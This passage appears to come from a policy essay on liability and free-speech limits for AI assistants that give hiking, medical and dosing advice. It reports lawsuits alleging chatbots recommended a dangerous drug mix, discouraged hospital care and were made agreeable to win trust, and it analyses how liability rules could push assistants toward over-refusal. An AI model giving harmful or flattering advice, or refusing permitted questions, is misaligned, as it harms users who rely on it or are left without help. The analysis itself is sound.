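| Stop suggesting a route that rescuers have reported | Repeat the question in different words a month later | The ghost trail on Mount Fromme |

The first requirement is practical. The Swiss Alpine Club grades mountain paths from T1, an easy walk, to T6, which involves exposed and difficult ground, and many entries in the free map OpenStreetMap include those grades. An assistant could decline to suggest anything above T2 to a family with a ten-year-old, or to walkers who have not described their experience. It would have to treat the difficulty of an ungraded path as unknown instead of easy.

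The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the assistant may bring up the same ledge when a question is worded differently. Checking each reply against a list of reported routes before the user sees it would prevent this better than another round of training.

The guideline also needs an exception for people who are already in trouble and have no time for a questionnaire. The assistant could first ask whether everyone is safe where they are, and give the local rescue number if anyone isn't.

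A voluntary guideline can have some legal force. In the EU, a company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, checkable promise in it may be breaking consumer law by misleading its customers. The requirements in the table are specific enough to check, unlike a promise to "provide accurate and responsible outdoor information". Developers might sign up because the guideline costs them little compared with device approval or financial authorisation, and because rescue teams could then recommend the assistants that pass its tests. If no developer signed, the rescuers could run the tests anyway and publish the results by name, as Which? did for questions about money.

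## Liability after harm, and free-speech limits on restriction

Even if no developer signs such a guideline, a hiker who breaks a leg on a bad route suggested by an assistant may still be able to sue. Liability is the main alternative to limits set in advance. It lets the assistant answer anything but makes its developer pay for harm the developer could reasonably have avoided. This approach appeals to people who disagree about much else. R Street prefers lawsuits after actual harm has occurred because they don't restrict access to advice. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold the companies responsible.

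### What an injured hiker would have to prove

Suppose a walker with no climbing experience asks an assistant for a shortcut between two huts. The assistant describes a climbers' ledge as a path, and the walker falls and breaks a leg. To win a claim for negligence, the walker has to prove four things:

| Element | Meaning | The claim is stronger if | The claim is weaker if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The law obliged the developer to take reasonable care not to injure this person | The assistant planned the route around what the walker had typed | It gave general information that anyone could read |
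| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have | Rescuers had already reported the ledge | Nobody had, and the reply told the walker to check a map |
| Causation | The injury would not have happened without that failure, and was a foreseeable result of it | The walker followed the suggested route | The walker had strayed from it |
| Damage | The walker suffered a loss that the law compensates | The leg is broken | The walker only had a frightening afternoon |

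A claim over the Crown Mountain rescue would probably fail on causation if the teenager's account is right, because he left his planned route by accident. A saved chat makes causation easier to examine, but the doctors in the bromide case had to guess what ChatGPT had written.

To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often use a comparison that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times its size (*L*):

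*B* < *P* × *L*

If one mountain route in a million leads to a fall that costs the walker $200,000, the expected harm is 20 cents per route. A developer that could check each route against a graded map for half a cent would be careless not to, but it would not be careless for failing to pay a mountain guide $5 per answer to read them all.

In most American states, a court would also reduce the damages for the walker's own mistakes. If it found the walker 40% at fault, perhaps for ignoring a sign, it would reduce the $200,000 to $120,000.

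Product liability is a separate claim, available only if the assistant is a product. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product. The defect can be a mistake in making one item, a flaw in the design, or missing instructions or warnings. For a design defect, many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which makes the claim similar to negligence. The walker could offer as an alternative an assistant that takes its routes from a graded map.

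### A chart, a mushroom book and a walking route

In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The crew had a chart made by Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to use the same scale, but their scales differed by a factor of five. Although the figures printed on the chart were correct, a federal appeals court in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) treated the chart as a product and accepted that the misleading drawings made it defective.

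Ten years later, the same court decided *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product because it feared strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. It compared the Jeppesen chart, a technical tool, to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its facts. The judges mentioned in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

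*Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011) is the closest case to the hiker's. Lauren Rosenberg followed Google's walking directions onto a rural highway in Utah with heavy traffic and no sidewalks, and a car hit her. The court held that Google owed her no duty that could support a negligence claim, as the legal-information site Enjuris explains. A trial court made this decision, so other courts need not follow it.

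| | Flight chart | Mushroom book | Google's walking route | Chatbot's route or dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the content | The company, from official data | Outside authors | The company's software | The company's software |
| Made for one person's request | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| How people use it | Directly, as a tool | By reading and interpreting it | Directly | Often directly |
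| Whether the user can see the danger | Hardly | Hardly | Mostly | Sometimes for a route, rarely for a dose |
| Result | A defective product | Not a product | No duty | Unsettled |

A dose given by a chatbot most resembles the chart. A reply of "8.75 ml" that leaves out the strength of the liquid has the same kind of fault as the chart, because the figure can be correct and still mislead the parent. A general explanation of how doctors calculate doses is closer to the mushroom book.

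How a court would treat a route is harder to predict. Walkers use it directly, as pilots use a chart, but the only decision about walking directions, in Rosenberg's case, favoured the company. A court could distinguish that case because Rosenberg could see the traffic, while a walker may not realise how exposed a ledge is until turning back is dangerous. Developers such as OpenAI also can't blame an outside author, which was the mushroom publisher's best argument, because their own models write the answers.

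A developer that knows about a danger is in a weaker legal position. Schoenbaum (2023) reported on a suit against Google by the family of Philip Paxson, who drowned in North Carolina in 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge while following Google Maps. The family alleged that people had told Google about the collapse. *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a McGraw Hill teaching note, treated these alleged reports as the key evidence, since Google had no duty to repair the bridge but arguably had a duty to redirect or warn drivers. There seems to be no published ruling on the point. By the same reasoning, someone hurt on Mount Fromme's ghost trail after rescuers complained about it would have a better claim than someone hurt before.

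### How courts have classed chatbots so far

The leading decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, does not concern advice. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI, and his mother sued. The company argued that its app was software and therefore not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that the app is a product only so far as the defect lies in its design, not in the ideas and expressions in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) interprets the ruling as extending reasoning that courts had already applied to social media. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the decision.

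The condition matters a great deal for the walker, who could describe the same accident as a problem of content (the assistant called a ledge a path) or of design (the assistant has no check that keeps climbing ground out of walking routes). A good lawyer can recast almost any wrong answer as a design flaw, so the condition may protect developers less than it seems to. It still requires the claimant to identify a safeguard that would have helped.

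Other courts have mostly dealt with procedure. In February 2026 a California judge grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The claims include strict liability, negligence and failure to warn, according to the National Law Review. In a federal suit over a murder-suicide, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the court refused, also without ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

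The Petrie-Flom Center points out that no court has defined reasonable care for an AI system. Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, probably gives developers little protection for text their own models write, because that text is not somebody else's post, but the extent of its coverage is unsettled.

### Suits over advice given to adults

Two suits filed in San Francisco in 2026 are about medical advice. Both involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and neither has reached a verdict.

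Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose. ChatGPT refused to advise him about drugs until a newer model began to do so in 2024. His family alleges that on the day of the overdose it recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add Benadryl. They claim defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things, and want a court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products.

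Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in July. ChatGPT misdiagnosed the symptoms of blood clots in his lungs for six weeks and discouraged him from going to hospital, according to his lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. FindLaw reports that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to rest in a recliner, and that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the clots on the immobility. If the doctor is right, the advice both caused the clots and delayed their treatment.

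Causation may be harder to prove in Nelson's case. OpenAI could argue that he would have taken drugs anyway, but his family can point to the specific combination that ChatGPT allegedly recommended that day. The Petrie-Flom Center argues that a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions would drive people to worse sources. Neither argument rules out holding OpenAI liable for this answer, if the allegation is true, because ChatGPT could have accurately warned him about the mixture without refusing to discuss it or recommending it.

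OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. It has responded similarly in Winters's case, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Withdrawing the old model is a reasonable answer to the demand that OpenAI pause its current products, but a poor one to the claim for damages, which concerns the version Nelson used.

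The suits that eight states filed on 14 October 2026 are broader. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately under their consumer-protection laws, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises the theory that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that trust is then abused through the advice. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida had already sued in June, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT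 Safety Claims*.

A state that sues over deception has to compare what the company told the public with how the product behaves. It usually doesn't have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person, so it avoids the problem of causation. But most of the allegations concern children, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI's reply also focused on protections for teenagers. A settlement could easily leave advice to adults unchanged.

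None of these suits seems to be about a mountain route or a pension. Someone who loses a pension through bad advice would have particular trouble, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss in negligence or product liability. They would usually need another kind of claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled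 to expect, taking into account how the company presents it and how people will foreseeably use it.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Its terms of service cannot exclude its liability. It does have a defence if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law rules this defence out.

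For a walker who falls in the Slovak Tatras, this looks much better than *Rosenberg*. But the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

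A developer will argue that a bad route is information, like the horseradish tip, while the walker will argue that the software malfunctioned when it produced it. The walker's argument seems better where the assistant has calculated something for one person, but no court has decided the point. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help the 58-year-old with the pension even if Britain were still in the EU.

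### Can an American state ban the answer?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech. It binds only governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic can still make their own assistants refuse requests. A state that tried to ban certain answers would first face a dispute about whether a chatbot's output is speech.

The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. One argument against treating it as speech is that a model has no opinions to express and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. Developers can reply that they decide how their models should answer, much as an editor sets a newspaper's policy. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff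 disputes it.

The best argument for free-speech protection is the user's interest in receiving information. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law against advertising prescription drug prices, partly because patients had an interest in knowing them. A parent's interest in knowing the correct dose is at least as strong, and it doesn't depend on whether a person or a program worked out the figure.

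If an assistant's output is speech, the next obstacle to restricting it is the Supreme Court's treatment of professionals' speech. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to give their clients certain notices. The Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It accepted that courts may be more lenient towards two kinds of law: those that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and those that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

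The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, challenged a Colorado law against "conversion therapy", meaning attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let her support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. They reasoned that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. They held that the lower courts should have applied much stricter review, and sent the case back.

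NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, concludes that states can no longer defend a ban on certain AI recommendations as a regulation of business conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) also predicts consequences for other laws on medical practice. In Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, an opponent of the *Chiles* ruling complains that it "dramatically shrinks" the power to limit what professionals tell people.

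Supporters of a licensing-based ban can reasonably distinguish it from Colorado's law, which let counsellors express one view and forbade the opposite one. A rule that only a licensed person may prescribe a dose takes no side, and the Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on subject matter but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". The six other justices in the majority did not join that opinion, so states can't count on it.

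Justice White's 1985 opinion in *Lowe*, the investment newsletter case, offers another reply, and Justice Jackson quoted the opinion in her dissent. White distinguished publishing from taking charge of a client's affairs and exercising judgment for that client. A state could use this distinction to restrict answers to "Should I give up my pension?" but not general explanations. It would still have to explain why the personal answer is conduct when Chiles's conversations with her own clients were speech.

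A broad ban on "substantive" professional advice therefore looks vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, though it might survive. Narrower rules are safer. A state can more easily punish a chatbot's false claim to be a doctor, because free-speech law has never fully protected fraud, and it can probably require a plain factual statement that the user is talking to a machine.

Liability after harm also has the advantage of leaving room for speech that harms nobody. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, but the Court rejected the comparison because a malpractice claimant must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. The right to sue in New York's S7263-A would fit this reasoning only partly, since it would require a loss but apparently no lack of care.

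### Careful answers or no answers

Liability can still lead a developer to make its assistant refuse questions if answering is expensive and refusing is free. In an invented example, parents ask an assistant a million questions a year about children's doses, and the developer earns $300,000 from them. Having the assistant ask about the strength of the liquid costs the developer $100,000 a year in total. Each serious overdose costs a family $100,000, and every family whose overdose follows an answer sues. Under negligence, families win only if the assistant failed to ask about the strength, while under strict liability they always win, as if every harmful answer were a defect.

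| What the developer does | Overdoses | Developer's profit or loss under negligence | Developer's profit or loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without asking about strength | 20 | −$1.7 million | −$1.7 million |
| Asks, then answers | 5 | +$200,000 | −$300,000 |
| Refuses | 30 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer does best if its assistant asks for details before answering, which is also safest for children. Under strict liability, the developer does best if the assistant refuses to answer, which leads to the most overdoses because more parents guess the dose. The developer pays nothing for those overdoses, since the law rarely makes a company liable for declining to help a stranger.

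If only one in thirty families sued, however, the developer would earn most by answering without asking, under either rule. Lawsuits could be rare because many families would never connect the illness with the chatbot, and many smaller injuries would not be worth a lawyer's time. Liability alone can therefore produce careless answers as well as over-refusal.

So far, lawsuits have not made OpenAI withdraw from health. It launched its new health features in July 2026, two months after Nelson's family asked a court to pause such products. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do in the future, because it has not yet lost a case of this kind, and one large verdict could lead it to reconsider.

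Legislators could make developers less tempted to have their assistants refuse questions by letting developers use good test results as evidence of reasonable care. A developer would have a good defence when a parent misread the bottle if its assistant had asked about the strength of the liquid and passed an independent dosing test, and the developer had corrected reported errors. If the developer had never tested the assistant, a court could treat that as careless in itself. The medical device rules, by contrast, give developers a reason to avoid testing.
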